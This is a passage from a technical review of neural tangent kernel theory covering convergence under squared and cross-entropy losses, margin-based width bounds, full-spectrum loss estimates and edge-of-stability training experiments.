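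Barboni and colleagues also determine when λ₀ is positive. Each training example contains a collection of tokens, the vectors a transformer processes. Each collection defines a log-sum-exp function, the logarithm of an average of exponentials. The kernel is positive definite exactly when these functions are linearly independent up to linear and constant terms. This holds with probability one for finite collections of tokens drawn independently from a continuous distribution.

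The limit on the initial loss is much harder to satisfy. If λ₀ stays the same, doubling the number of examples reduces the permitted loss by a factor of eight. One common initialisation sets all the value matrices to zero, so the transformer at first returns its input token unchanged. The initial squared loss then depends only on how far the targets are from the input tokens, and widening the network cannot reduce it. For that initialisation, the theorem covers only tasks whose targets are close to the inputs.

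## Classification losses: why smoothness and a positive definite kernel are not enough

Most of the proofs above use the squared loss, for which ½‖g‖² equals L, so the gradient is small only when the loss is small. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is also smooth in the outputs, so a small enough step still lowers it. But its gradient shrinks too quickly for the loss to fall at a geometric rate, and the parameters have no finite point to converge to.

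### The logistic and cross-entropy losses

With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the network needs only one output u. The number 1/(1 + e^(−u)) serves as the probability of class +1. The logistic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class:

ℓ = log(1 + e^(−z)), where z = yu.

The prediction is correct when z is positive. The slope of ℓ with respect to z is −p, where p = 1/(1 + e^z) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong class. The second derivative is p(1 − p), which is at most ¼. Each example's loss depends only on its own output, so the total loss is smooth in the outputs with β = ¼.

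With more than two classes, the network has one output per class. The softmax function exponentiates these outputs and divides by their sum to give probabilities s. For target probabilities q, the cross-entropy loss is −Σ qₖ log sₖ, and its gradient with respect to the outputs is s − q. The target is usually one-hot, meaning the correct class has probability 1 and the others 0. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* proves that β = ½ for this loss.

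The one-step bound therefore holds for both losses. For the logistic loss it is

L(u′) ≤ L(u) − η(1 − ηλmax/8) gᵀKg,

which guarantees a decrease for any η below 8/λmax as long as gᵀKg is positive.

### One example is enough to break the PL inequality

For one example with y = 1 and a linear model with K = 1, the loss approaches zero as u grows but never reaches it. So L* = 0, and the PL inequality in the outputs requires ½p² ≥ αℓ for some fixed α > 0.

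| Output u | Loss ℓ | Gradient size p | ½p²/ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0033 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.000023 |

For large u, p is almost equal to ℓ, so the last column is about half the loss. It goes to zero as u grows, so no positive α works for every u.

The same happens whenever the data are separable, meaning that a linear model can classify every example correctly. *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (2018) proves that the logistic loss then has infimum zero and no minimiser. If the kernel is positive definite (λmin > 0), the linearised network can produce any outputs on the training inputs, so it can separate them under any labelling. The condition that guarantees a perfect fit under the squared loss therefore rules out a finite minimiser under the logistic loss. But if the same input appears twice with opposite labels,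 K is singular and the logistic loss has a finite minimiser, u = 0.

Under gradient flow the example has an exact solution. Since du/dt = 1/(1 + e^u), starting from u = 0 gives

u + e^u = t + 1.

The output grows like log t and the loss shrinks like 1/t. The loss reaches 0.01 at about t = 103, 0.001 at t = 1,005 and 0.0001 at t = 10,008. Under the squared loss with the same kernel, each tenfold reduction in the loss would take 1.15 units of time.

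For N examples and a fixed kernel, the one-step bound gives the same kind of rate. Let L₀ be the initial loss and c = (1 − e^(−L₀))/L₀. While the loss is at most L₀, each example has p ≥ cℓ, so ‖g‖² ≥ c²L²/N. The guaranteed decrease is then proportional to L² instead of L, and after t steps

L ≤ L₀/(1 + aL₀t), with a = η(1 − ηλmax/8) λmin c²/N.

In the one-example problem with η = 1, this bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.0022 after 1,000 steps. The actual loss is about 0.0010, so the slow rate is not an artefact of the bound. The slow rate depends on keeping the step size fixed. The curvature p(1 − p) shrinks with the loss, so later steps can be larger. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly for Logistic Regression on Separable Data* (2023) and *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) prove geometric rates for linear classifiers,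 the latter with a special step-size scheme.

### The parameters keep moving

In the proofs for wide networks, the parameters travel a finite distance over all time because their speed decays geometrically. In the one-example problem, the speed decays like 1/t and the distance grows without limit. The distance equals u, which is about 6.9 at t = 1,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000. Jacot and colleagues' theorem still applies over any fixed interval of training time, because each p is at most 1, but the extension to all time fails.

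Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, prove that this failure occurs in fully connected and residual ReLU networks of every finite width. Suppose λmin stayed above a positive constant forever. Since dL/dt = −gᵀKg, the loss would fall at a rate at least proportional to ‖g‖². The loss cannot fall below zero, so g would have to vanish and every training output would grow without limit. The parameters would then diverge, and so would the kernel. The kernel therefore cannot stay close to its infinite-width limit for all time. If λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting matrix, the largest gap between the kernel and its limit over all time is at least λ₀/(2N²) for some pair of inputs.

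This threshold does not shrink with width, but it is small, about 0.0001 for λ₀ = 0.05 and N = 16 examples. The argument supports a larger value. Either the kernel diverges or λmin comes arbitrarily close to zero. In both cases the change in the matrix must reach or approach λ₀, so the gap in some entry must reach or approach λ₀/N, which is 0.003 here. The theorem does not give the time at which the gap appears, and Yu and colleagues leave open whether the kernel diverges.

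It kept growing in their experiments. They trained a network of width 2,000 on six points on a circle with alternating labels, and after 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) the outputs were still moving apart at all six. They also trained a network of width 500 on MNIST for 100,000 epochs, with odd and even digits as the two classes. The kernel values drifted at the three points they tracked. They conclude that NTK theory does not apply to classification. This conclusion is too strong for training that stops after a finite time, since they also accept that the kernel of a wide network stays close to its limit early in training.

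How long "early" lasts depends on how small the loss gets. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, study this for networks simple enough to solve, using the exponential loss e^(−z), which behaves like the logistic loss when z is large. A one-input version of their two-layer network is f = a² − b², with both parameters starting at α. The initial output is zero and the kernel is 4(a² + b²). Gradient flow keeps the product ab equal to α², so the kernel depends only on the output:

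K = 4√(f² + 4α⁴).

It doubles when f reaches about 3.46α². With α = 1, the loss at that point is 0.03. With α = 3 it is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and with α = 10 about 10⁻¹⁵⁰, far below any loss that matters in practice.

Moroshko and colleagues prove that, with two layers, the boundary of the kernel regime generally has this form, a loss of e^(−cα²) for some constant c, and that α² becomes αʰ with h layers. Training stays in the kernel regime if we fix the target loss and increase α, but leaves it if we fix α and train indefinitely. For the squared loss, the order of these limits does not matter, because at large α the whole path stays close to that of the linearised model. Increasing the width has an effect similar to increasing α.

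### Stopping at a target

If the aim is only to classify the training set correctly, the fading gradient does no harm. A misclassified example has p ≥ ½, so ‖g‖² is at least ¼ until every example is correct. With a fixed kernel and η = 4/λmax, each step before that point lowers the loss by at least λmin/(2λmax). Starting from zero outputs, where the loss is N log 2, the number of such steps is at most

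2N log 2 · λmax/λmin.

For the earlier 2 × 2 kernel, with eigenvalues 0.2 and 1.8, that is about 25 steps. Allen-Zhu and colleagues use the same idea for deep ReLU networks. Their upper bound on the number of steps is of order N⁶ times the squared depth, divided by the square of the smallest distance between inputs.

To show that training reaches a small loss ε, we need the PL inequality only where the loss is above ε. In that region, the loss as a function of the outputs satisfies the inequality with α = c²ε/(2N). This constant shrinks with ε, so a width requirement based on it grows as a power of 1/ε.

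### Margins in place of eigenvalues

Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, avoid this growth by dropping λmin altogether. They use the one-hidden-layer ReLU network of Du and colleagues, with the logistic loss averaged over the examples. In place of a positive λmin they assume a margin. Let v be a rule that assigns to each initial weight vector w a direction v(w) of length at most 1. The data have margin κ if some such rule satisfies

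yᵢ E[v(w)·xᵢ 1(w·xᵢ > 0)] ≥ κ for every i,

where E averages over Gaussian w and the factor 1(w·xᵢ > 0) is 1 if the neuron is active on xᵢ and 0 otherwise. In other words, moving every neuron in its assigned direction raises every zᵢ at a rate of at least κ. Since a neuron is active on a given input half the time, κ cannot exceed ½.

For a target loss ε and failure probability 3δ, define

D = (4/κ)[√(2 log(4N/δ)) + log(4/ε)].

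If m ≥ 4096D²/κ⁶ and η ≤ 1, the loss averaged over the first T = ⌈2D²/(ηε)⌉ steps is at most ε. The required width is therefore polylogarithmic, meaning it grows only as a power of the logarithms of N, 1/ε and 1/δ.

The proof compares the weights W with a reference point W* at distance at most D from the start, where the linearised network has loss at most ε/4. D needs to grow only like log(1/ε) because the logistic loss decays exponentially in z. Each step then satisfies

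ηL(W) ≤ ‖W − W*‖² − ‖W′ − W*‖² + ηε/2,

where W′ is the result of the step. Adding up T steps cancels all the distances except the first and last, so the average loss is at most D²/(ηT) + ε/2, which is at most ε. The inequality relies on the slope of the logistic loss never exceeding the loss itself in size. The feature that broke the PL inequality is useful here, because it makes the steps small once the loss is small. No neuron moves further than 4D/(κ√m), so the parameters do drift, but only logarithmically in 1/ε.

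A width that grows polylogarithmically can still be very large. For N = 1,000, κ = 0.1 and δ = ε = 0.01, the theorem requires about 8 × 10¹⁴ neurons. A thousand times as many examples raises this by only 23%, but halving κ raises it 256-fold. Even at κ = ½, the requirement is about 2 billion neurons.

The margin κ depends on the labels, unlike λmin. Two nearly identical inputs with the same label make λmin tiny but need not reduce the margin. If the labels are random, Ji and Telgarsky show that with probability 0.9 the margin is at most 1/√(20N). The factor 1/κ⁸ in the width is then at least (20N)⁴, so the width again grows polynomially with N. The margin can be much larger when the labels are structured. In one example, the label depends on only two of the d input coordinates, and κ is at least 1/(60d) although there are 2ᵈ possible inputs. Ji and Telgarsky also show that this kind of proof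 cannot avoid some dependence on κ. If d is at least 20 and the width is at most √(d − 2)/4, then with probability at least ½ the network's initial gradients cannot separate even four of these inputs.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?*, extend the result to deep networks whose width is polynomial in the depth and polylogarithmic in N and 1/ε. They prove that the trained network's training loss gets within a factor of three of the loss of the best linearised network near the starting point. The linearised network may misclassify a small fraction of the training set. Without a separation assumption, their width requirement goes back up to order N¹².

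### Giving the loss a finite minimum

The alternative is to change the loss so that its minimum lies at finite outputs. Label smoothing does this by moving a little target probability to the wrong classes. With two classes and a target of 0.95 for the correct one, the loss is lowest at u = log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, treat label smoothing as one of many convex penalties on the outputs. In linear classifiers, such penalties make the outputs cluster around a finite target instead of growing without limit.

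Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues work out what this does to the kernel in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*. They study gradient flow on

L(u) + ½ρ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ is the starting point and ρ ≥ 0 sets how strongly the penalty pulls the parameters back to it. The network has a linear output layer and smooth activations. Softmax belongs to the loss, as Liu and colleagues' analysis of non-linear outputs requires. The main theorem has different conditions with and without the penalty, and they need to hold only for outputs whose loss is no higher than a bound on the initial loss:

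- With ρ > 0, L must be convex in the outputs and its gradient g must be bounded.
- With ρ = 0, the second-derivative matrix of L must be positive definite, and ‖g‖² must lie between 2μ(L − L*) and 2M(L − L*) for some positive μ and M. The lower limit is the PL inequality in the outputs.

In both cases, for large enough m and with high probability, the network's outputs differ from those of its linearisation by at most a constant times (log m)ᶜ/√m, where the exponent c depends on the architecture. This bound holds at every input in a bounded region and at all training times, which is not true for one-hot targets without a penalty.

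For ρ = 0, the proof follows the earlier pattern: the loss falls geometrically, so the upper limit on ‖g‖² makes the parameters' speed decay geometrically too. For ρ > 0, the proof does not need λmin. The penalty adds ρ times the identity to the second-derivative matrix of the loss. The rest of that matrix is the sum of JᵀBJ, which has no negative eigenvalues because L is convex, and a curvature term that shrinks with width. In a wide enough network, every eigenvalue of the full matrix is therefore at least ρ/2, and the gradient decays at least as fast as e^(−ρt/2). For cross-entropy, the constants in the proof require a width of at least order N²/ρ².

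| Loss | ρ = 0 | ρ > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | Covered | Covered |
| Cross-entropy, all target probabilities positive | Covered | Covered |
| Cross-entropy, one-hot targets | Not covered | Covered |
| Squared error of the predicted probabilities (Brier score) | Not covered | Not covered |

The second row needs a qualification because the second-derivative matrix of ordinary cross-entropy has a zero eigenvalue. Adding the same number to all of an example's outputs does not change the softmax probabilities. With ρ = 0, the theorem therefore covers the probabilities, but the outputs only up to such a shift. Fixing one class's output at zero removes this exception. The Brier score does not meet the theorem's conditions because it is not convex in the outputs. Plenk and colleagues give an example with one training point in which the penalised objective has a local minimum near u = 0.98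 and its global minimum near 5.24. The theorem also does not cover ordinary weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero instead of θ₀ and, in the infinite-width limit, drives the network's output to zero.

The theorem for smoothed labels relies on a very small constant, μ. The proof sets it to half the smallest value of e^(−L₀/q), where L₀ bounds the initial total loss over all examples and q runs over the target probabilities. For one example with targets 0.95 and 0.05 and equal initial outputs, this gives μ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷, but along the actual training path the inequality holds with μ ≈ 0.095. The gap widens quickly with more data because L₀ is a total, and for ten such examples the proof's μ is about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹. The required width grows as μ shrinks, so for label smoothing alone the theorem establishes what happens in the limit but gives no usable width.

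The penalty has a different drawback, because training no longer minimises the original loss. In the linearised network, the final outputs u satisfy Kg + ρ(u − u₀) = 0, where u₀ is the vector of initial outputs. For the one-example problem with ρ = 0.01 and u₀ = 0, this gives u ≈ 3.36 and leaves a logistic loss of 0.034.

Plenk and colleagues tested both remedies on the MNIST task that Yu and colleagues used, again tracking the kernel at three inputs. With one-hot labels and no penalty, the kernel diverged as before. With label smoothing alone, it settled after moving noticeably from its starting value, which they attribute to the small μ. With ρ = 0.01, it stayed almost constant, even in a fairly narrow network. In a smaller test with three classes and one-dimensional inputs, the kernel of the outputs before softmax stayed constant, but the kernel of the softmax probabilities did not.

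## Numerical comparison of the bounds with measured loss curves

The convergence theorems above give upper bounds on the loss, and a real loss curve can lie far below them. For the squared loss and a fixed kernel, the eigenvalues of K and the initial error determine the whole curve, so no bound is needed. We can compare this curve with the λmin bound to see how loose the bound is, and with measured losses to see how well a fixed kernel describes a real network.

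### The full-spectrum formula

With a fixed kernel, each gradient step multiplies the residual r by I − ηK, where I is the identity matrix. Along an eigenvector vᵢ of K, of length 1, this means multiplying by 1 − ηλᵢ, so after t steps

L(t) = ½ Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ (vᵢᵀr₀)².

If the steps are small, the error component that shrinks most slowly is multiplied by 1 − ηλmin at each step. A bound that applies this factor to every component is exact only when the whole initial error lies along that component's eigenvector. Otherwise, it overestimates the remaining error.

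In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) prove that the formula, with the infinite-width kernel matrix as K, describes real gradient descent on the one-hidden-layer ReLU network of Du and colleagues. They start from small weights, so the initial outputs are almost zero and r₀ is almost −y. How fast the network trains then depends on the labels. At every step, the length of the residual differs from the formula's value by at most ε. The proof requires a width of order N⁷/(λ₀⁴κ²δ⁴ε²), where κ is the scale of the initial weights and δ is the failure probability. This is even larger than the N⁶ of the original convergence theorem.

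The earlier matrix K = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], with eigenvalue 1.8 along (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1), shows how much the labels affect the speed of training. With zero initial outputs and η = 0.5, each step multiplies the error by 0.1 if the labels are (1, 1), so the loss falls to a hundredth of its initial value in one step. If the labels are (1, −1), each step multiplies the error by 0.9, and the same fall takes 22 steps. The network therefore learns to give the two similar inputs the same output faster than it learns to tell them apart. The one-step bound based on λmin guarantees the hundredfold fall after 40 steps for either set of labels.

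### More data makes the λmin rate worse

*On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Su and Yang, 2019) proves that the guaranteed rate goes to zero as the training set grows. The paper averages the loss over the examples, which divides K by N. For the same kind of ReLU network, the eigenvalues of K/N approach a fixed infinite sequence that tends to zero. The smallest eigenvalue therefore goes to zero, while the largest approaches a positive value, so the step size cannot grow to compensate. One reason the smallest eigenvalue shrinks is that a larger sample contains closer pairs of inputs, and the closest pair limits λmin.

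Training need not slow down in the same way. Su and Yang show that if the target function lies in the span of finitely many eigenspaces of the limiting kernel, the training error falls at a rate independent of N until it reaches order 1/√N. A width of order N log N is enough for this. The result assumes a fixed input dimension, and it is weaker than a proof of convergence to zero because it leaves an error of order 1/√N.

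### How real labels line up with the kernel

Arora and colleagues tested how labels affect training speed on two classes of MNIST and two of CIFAR-10, using 10,000 training images from each dataset. They trained a network of width 10,000 with the true labels, with random labels, and with the eigenvector of the smallest eigenvalue as labels. The true labels had large components along the top eigenvectors and gave the fastest training. Random labels had nearly equal components along all the eigenvectors and trained more slowly. The eigenvector labels trained extremely slowly, as the formula predicts. For N = 10,000, the factor N⁷ alone brings the width required by the theorem to 10²⁸, so the formula's qualitative predictions hold far outside the range where the proof applies.

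A more precise relation comes from Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*. Leaving out the top few eigenvalues, they find that

(vᵢᵀy)² ∝ λᵢ² and (vᵢᵀr)² ∝ λᵢ.

They call the first relation label alignment and the second residual alignment. They tested a fully connected network with five hidden layers of width 512 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They also tested a network with five convolutional layers of 32 to 256 channels on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of Tiny ImageNet. Both relations held throughout training, although the kernels of networks this narrow can change.

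To avoid rounding errors in the small eigenvalues, Marreddy and Liu computed each kernel on a batch of 100 images and averaged the results over 500 batches. The averages show a clear trend but not how much individual components scatter around it. Kernels computed on 100 images also lack the much smaller eigenvalues of the full training set's kernel.

An older measurement casts some doubt on the exponent 2. Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, studied Gaussian and Laplace kernels instead of a tangent kernel. With the classes merged into two groups, they found that the squared label component along the eigenvector of rank i falls as i^(−1.36) for MNIST and i^(−1.07) for CIFAR-10. For a bounded kernel, the eigenvalues of K/N have a bounded sum, so if they follow a power law in i over the whole spectrum, they must fall faster than 1/i. The squared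 label components would then be proportional to λᵢ raised to a power below 1.36 for MNIST and below 1.07 for CIFAR-10, not to λᵢ². The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the kernels and sample sizes differ, but the exponent 2 may not hold for other kernels or larger datasets.

### Where the exponents might come from

Marreddy and Liu derive the exponent 2 from a training set of two unit-length inputs separated by a small angle θ. In an infinitely wide ReLU network of any depth, λmin is roughly proportional to θ, as in the earlier formula for one hidden layer. Its eigenvector is (1, −1)/√2, and the squared label component along it is (y₁ − y₂)²/2. If the labels are a Lipschitz function of the inputs, |y₁ − y₂| is at most a constant times θ. The squared component is therefore at most of order θ², the same order as λmin².

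Reducing θ tenfold shrinks λmin about tenfold but shrinks the upper bound on the squared label component a hundredfold. So when the labels vary smoothly, very little of the error lies in the direction that training reduces most slowly.

This argument gives only an upper limit on the label component, which is exactly zero if the two labels are equal. The exponent also depends on ReLU's kink. For a smooth activation, λmin shrinks like θ², so the same reasoning would give an exponent of 1. For larger datasets, Marreddy and Liu prove the result for at least one eigenvector associated with a close pair, but not for most of the spectrum.

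The residual is harder to explain. Marreddy and Liu suggest that it follows a similar law because the untrained network is also a fairly smooth function of its input. But in the two-point case, smoothness would again give an exponent of 2, not the measured 1. Seroussi, Alemi and colleagues (2023) offer another explanation in *Speed Limits for Deep Learning*. If the initial outputs are large compared with the targets, the residual is mostly a random Gaussian vector whose covariance is the matrix Σ from the background section. Its average squared component along an eigenvector of Σ equals the corresponding eigenvalue. If Σ and K have similar spectra and eigenvectors, the exponent is 1.

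For two close inputs to a ReLU network, the spectra of Σ and K differ because the smallest eigenvalue of Σ shrinks like θ², while that of K shrinks like θ. Seroussi and colleagues ignore such differences, arguing that the two kernels perform similarly. Their account may still hold for most of the spectrum of real data, but neither paper proves that the exponent is 1.

### The trace estimate and the measured curve

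Residual alignment makes the full-spectrum formula simpler. If (vᵢᵀr₀)² = cλᵢ for every i, then

L(t) = (c/2) Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ λᵢ = (c/2) tr[(I − ηK)²ᵗK],

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and also of its eigenvalues. The initial loss fixes c, so the estimate needs the kernel matrix and one number, but no individual label.

Marreddy and Liu compared the trace estimate and the bound e^(−ηλmin t)L(0) with the measured loss of their convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 200 full-batch gradient steps with η = 0.01. They computed K once, at initialisation. The measured loss fell quickly and the trace estimate followed it closely, while the λmin bound stayed almost flat. If λmin were 0.01, for instance, the bound would fall by only 2% over the whole run. The trace estimate also did much better than the λmin bound for the fully connected network on four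 datasets.

This agreement was tested on only part of the spectrum. With these settings, a component's contribution to the loss shrinks by a factor of e or more only if its eigenvalue is at least 0.25. Components with much smaller eigenvalues hardly move in 200 steps. The run therefore mainly tests the larger eigenvalues, and the top few of these do not follow the alignment relations. Seroussi and colleagues trained a different five-layer convolutional network on up to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and attributed most of the early drop in loss to the first few eigenvalues, although accuracy barely improved during that drop.

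The theorem behind the estimate assumes residual alignment for every eigenvalue, including the top ones. It requires constants c and d, with d much smaller than c, such that

(c − d)λᵢ ≤ (vᵢᵀr₀)² ≤ (c + d)λᵢ for all i.

Under this condition, Marreddy and Liu prove that the loss of a wide enough fully connected network lies between (c − d)/2 and (c + d)/2 times the trace, to within ε/2. Averages over 500 batches cannot establish this condition. If the residual is a Gaussian vector, as in the explanation above, the condition almost certainly fails, because the standard deviation of each squared component is √2 times its mean. The estimate could still be accurate, since random deviations partly cancel when many components contribute to the sum.

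λmin disappears from the rate but not from the theorem's other conditions. For a network with L hidden layers, the required width grows as λmin to the power −(6L + 4). With five hidden layers, halving λmin multiplies the width by 2³⁴, or about 17 billion. The proof still uses the worst-case λmin argument to keep the parameters near their starting point, and only then calculates the loss from the full spectrum.

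Without the alignment condition, the trace estimate is not an upper bound on the loss. In the 2 × 2 example with labels (1, −1) and zero initial outputs, the loss after ten steps is 0.122, but the trace estimate, scaled to the correct initial loss of 1, is 0.012. A guarantee that holds for any labels has to use λmin instead. If the labels are known, the full-spectrum formula is better than either, because it uses the actual components of the residual and needs no alignment assumption.

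### What random labels would do

Suppose the labels are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability and the initial outputs are zero. The average of (vᵢᵀy)² is then 1 for every eigenvector, whatever the kernel. The average loss is

½ tr[(I − ηK)²ᵗ],

which is the trace estimate with c = 1 and without the last factor of K. That factor gives little weight to the slow directions, and random labels remove it.

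The table gives the training time ηt at which the loss reaches a tenth of its initial value, assuming small steps and 1,000 examples with eigenvalues λᵢ = 1/i². The smallest eigenvalue, λmin, is therefore one millionth.

| Squared error components | Case | Time ηt |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to λᵢ² | Label alignment, zero initial outputs | 1.4 |
| Proportional to λᵢ | Residual alignment | 14 |
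| All equal | Random labels | 460,000 |
| All on the slowest eigenvector | Worst case behind the λmin bound | 1,150,000 |

For random labels, the λmin bound is too slow by a factor of only 2.5. The trace estimate, on the other hand, would be badly wrong: when it predicts that a tenth of the loss remains, 99% of it does. The worst case is therefore not far from what happens when the labels have nothing to do with the inputs. Real datasets train much faster because similar inputs usually have similar labels. (Arora and colleagues build a bound on test error from the same components.)

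Even with alignment, the predicted loss in the second row falls roughly as 1/√t over most of the curve, not geometrically, because at any time the remaining loss comes mostly from directions that the network has only begun to learn. The loss reaches a hundredth of its initial value at ηt ≈ 1,300, which takes about 90 times as long as reaching a tenth. *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks* (2021) derives this kind of power law for the loss whenever both the eigenvalues and the error components follow power laws.

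The same tail limits how much the new bound improves the guaranteed time to reach a very small loss. If λᵢ falls as i^(−q) with q > 1, the time guaranteed by Marreddy and Liu is, up to constants and logarithms, the smaller of ε^(−q/(q−1))/η and N^q/η. The second is the time given by the λmin bound. An ε much larger than λmin does not by itself make the new bound tighter, although Marreddy and Liu argue that it is tighter because ε is usually that large. For q = 2 and N = 1,000, λmin is of order 10⁻⁶, but the first time is smaller only if ε is above about 10⁻³. The improvement is large early in training and disappears near a perfect fit.

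### Predicting training time in advance

If the formula describes real training, one can use it to predict a loss curve before training. Zancato, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Training Time Without Training*, did this for fine-tuning, in which a network already trained on one task continues training on another. They used ResNets, convolutional networks with shortcut connections, that others had trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. Each new task had five classes with up to 150 images per class. The equation for the outputs has no closed-form solution under cross-entropy loss, so they computed K at the pretrained weights and solved the equation numerically.

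Zancato and colleagues measured how many steps the loss took to come within a chosen margin of its value after 150 steps. For the predicted curve, they used the predicted final value, so the test checks the curve's shape more than its height. In 95% of cases, the predicted number of steps was within 13% of the true number for full-batch gradient descent and within 20% for random batches. Prediction was about 30 to 45 times faster than training. Predictions were usually worse near the end of training, the phase that the small eigenvalues control. For CIFAR-10 at low learning rates, the average error was 3 steps with a margin of 40% and 9 steps with a margin of 1%.

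Fine-tuning suits the method because the parameters start near a solution, but the weights of the real network and its linearisation could still differ substantially while their outputs agreed. Zancato and colleagues do not expect the same accuracy for ordinary networks trained from scratch. Under gradient flow with squared loss, the formula is a sum of decaying exponentials, so the predicted loss always falls more and more slowly. It therefore cannot reproduce a loss that stalls and then drops sharply, whatever the kernel's eigenvalues.

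The method failed on networks with sine activations that each store one image. *Predicting the Encoding Error of SIRENs* (2024) reports that curves extrapolated from the initial kernel levelled off very early, as if the network would learn only the image's average colour. These networks had too few parameters to fit every pixel, so K had zero eigenvalues and the formula predicted that part of the error would never decay. When the kernel was recomputed during training, its eigenvalues had grown so much by about 128 steps that the linear model became unstable at the learning rate of 0.002, and the predicted loss rose exponentially. For the squared loss, this happens once ηλmax exceeds 2, the step-size limit derived earlier for a fixed kernel.

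## Experiments with large steps, and bounds that let smoothness vary

A real network can recover from steps that would make its linearisation diverge, because its kernel and its sharpness change as it trains.

The descent lemma in parameter space guarantees that a gradient step lowers the loss if the sharpness stays below 2/η along the whole step. With a step size of η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. Above the threshold, the lemma no longer guarantees a decrease, and on a quadratic loss gradient descent diverges. The lemma could therefore explain why gradient descent succeeds on neural networks if the sharpness stays below 2/η throughout training, which experiments can check.

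### The sharpness rises to 2/η and stays there

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) first tested this explanation systematically in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They used full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all the examples, and measured the sharpness during training. One network had two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons and was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a step size of 2/600, its sharpness rose for almost the whole run but stayed below the threshold of 600 until the network reached 99% accuracy on these images. Cohen and colleagues call this tendency to rise progressive sharpening.

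With η = 0.01, the sharpness rose in the same way until it reached 200. The parameters then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector of the loss's second-derivative matrix, and the oscillation grew as it would on a quadratic. At first it was too small to affect the loss noticeably, but after about 215 steps the loss jumped. The loss then came back down, whereas on a quadratic it would have kept growing. It continued to fall over the long run, with many short rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

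They found the same behaviour in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, each trained with both squared loss and cross-entropy. It also appeared in a transformer trained on text, a small one-dimensional regression and deep linear networks. Standard momentum, which adds a fraction b of the previous step to each new one, raises the threshold on a quadratic to (2 + 2b)/η. When they trained with momentum, the sharpness levelled off at this higher value.

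Smaller steps could avoid the regime, but they would make training much slower. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG convolutional network on all of CIFAR-10 with a close approximation to gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A fixed step size that never crosses the threshold must therefore be below about 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at η = 0.16. Setting the step size to 1 divided by the current sharpness makes the loss fall at every step, but the network trained more slowly this way than with a fixed step size of 1 divided by the initial sharpness, which often raised the loss.

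In another run, Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near the new threshold of 300. So the step size, not a natural limit, had kept the sharpness near 200.

These results are consistent with the convergence theorems for wide networks, which assume steps small enough, and networks wide enough, that the sharpness never reaches the threshold. In the experiments, wider networks sharpened less, as did shallower networks and those trained on easier tasks. But the theorems do not describe standard networks at practical step sizes. Any proof that the loss falls at every step, such as the one by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, does not cover these runs.

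With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually drops near the end of training, because the loss's second derivative p(1 − p) shrinks as the predictions become confident. The largest kernel eigenvalue keeps growing even then. With random batches, the sharpness does not settle at a predictable value, but larger steps and smaller batches both lower it.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) followed the oscillation in finer detail in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (ICLR 2025). They trained a vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10 with squared loss and η = 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. The oscillation then grew until the loss rose, the sharpness dropped quickly below 200, and the oscillation died down. This cycle repeated for the rest of the run. The drop in sharpness keeps the run from diverging, so a theory of large steps has to explain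 it.

### A two-layer model that recovers from divergence

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, had already found a model simple enough to show such a drop by hand. It has one hidden layer of m neurons without an activation function, and one training example with input 1 and target 0. If p and q are the vectors of input and output weights, the output is f = p·q/√m, the loss is f²/2, and the kernel is the single number

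λ = (‖p‖² + ‖q‖²)/m.

A gradient step subtracts ηfq/√m from p and ηfp/√m from q. Multiplying out the new weights gives exact formulas for the new output and kernel:

f′ = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/m) f,

λ′ = λ + (ηf²/m)(ηλ − 4).

Suppose m = 100 and f = λ = 1 at the start. A fixed kernel would allow step sizes up to 2. With η = 3, the run goes as follows.

| Step | Output f | Kernel λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
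| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1.91 | 0.97 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 3.02 | 0.85 | 4.56 |
| 3 | −2.21 | 0.45 | 2.44 |
| 4 | −0.17 | 0.069 | 0.014 |
| 5 | −0.13 | 0.066 | 0.0089 |

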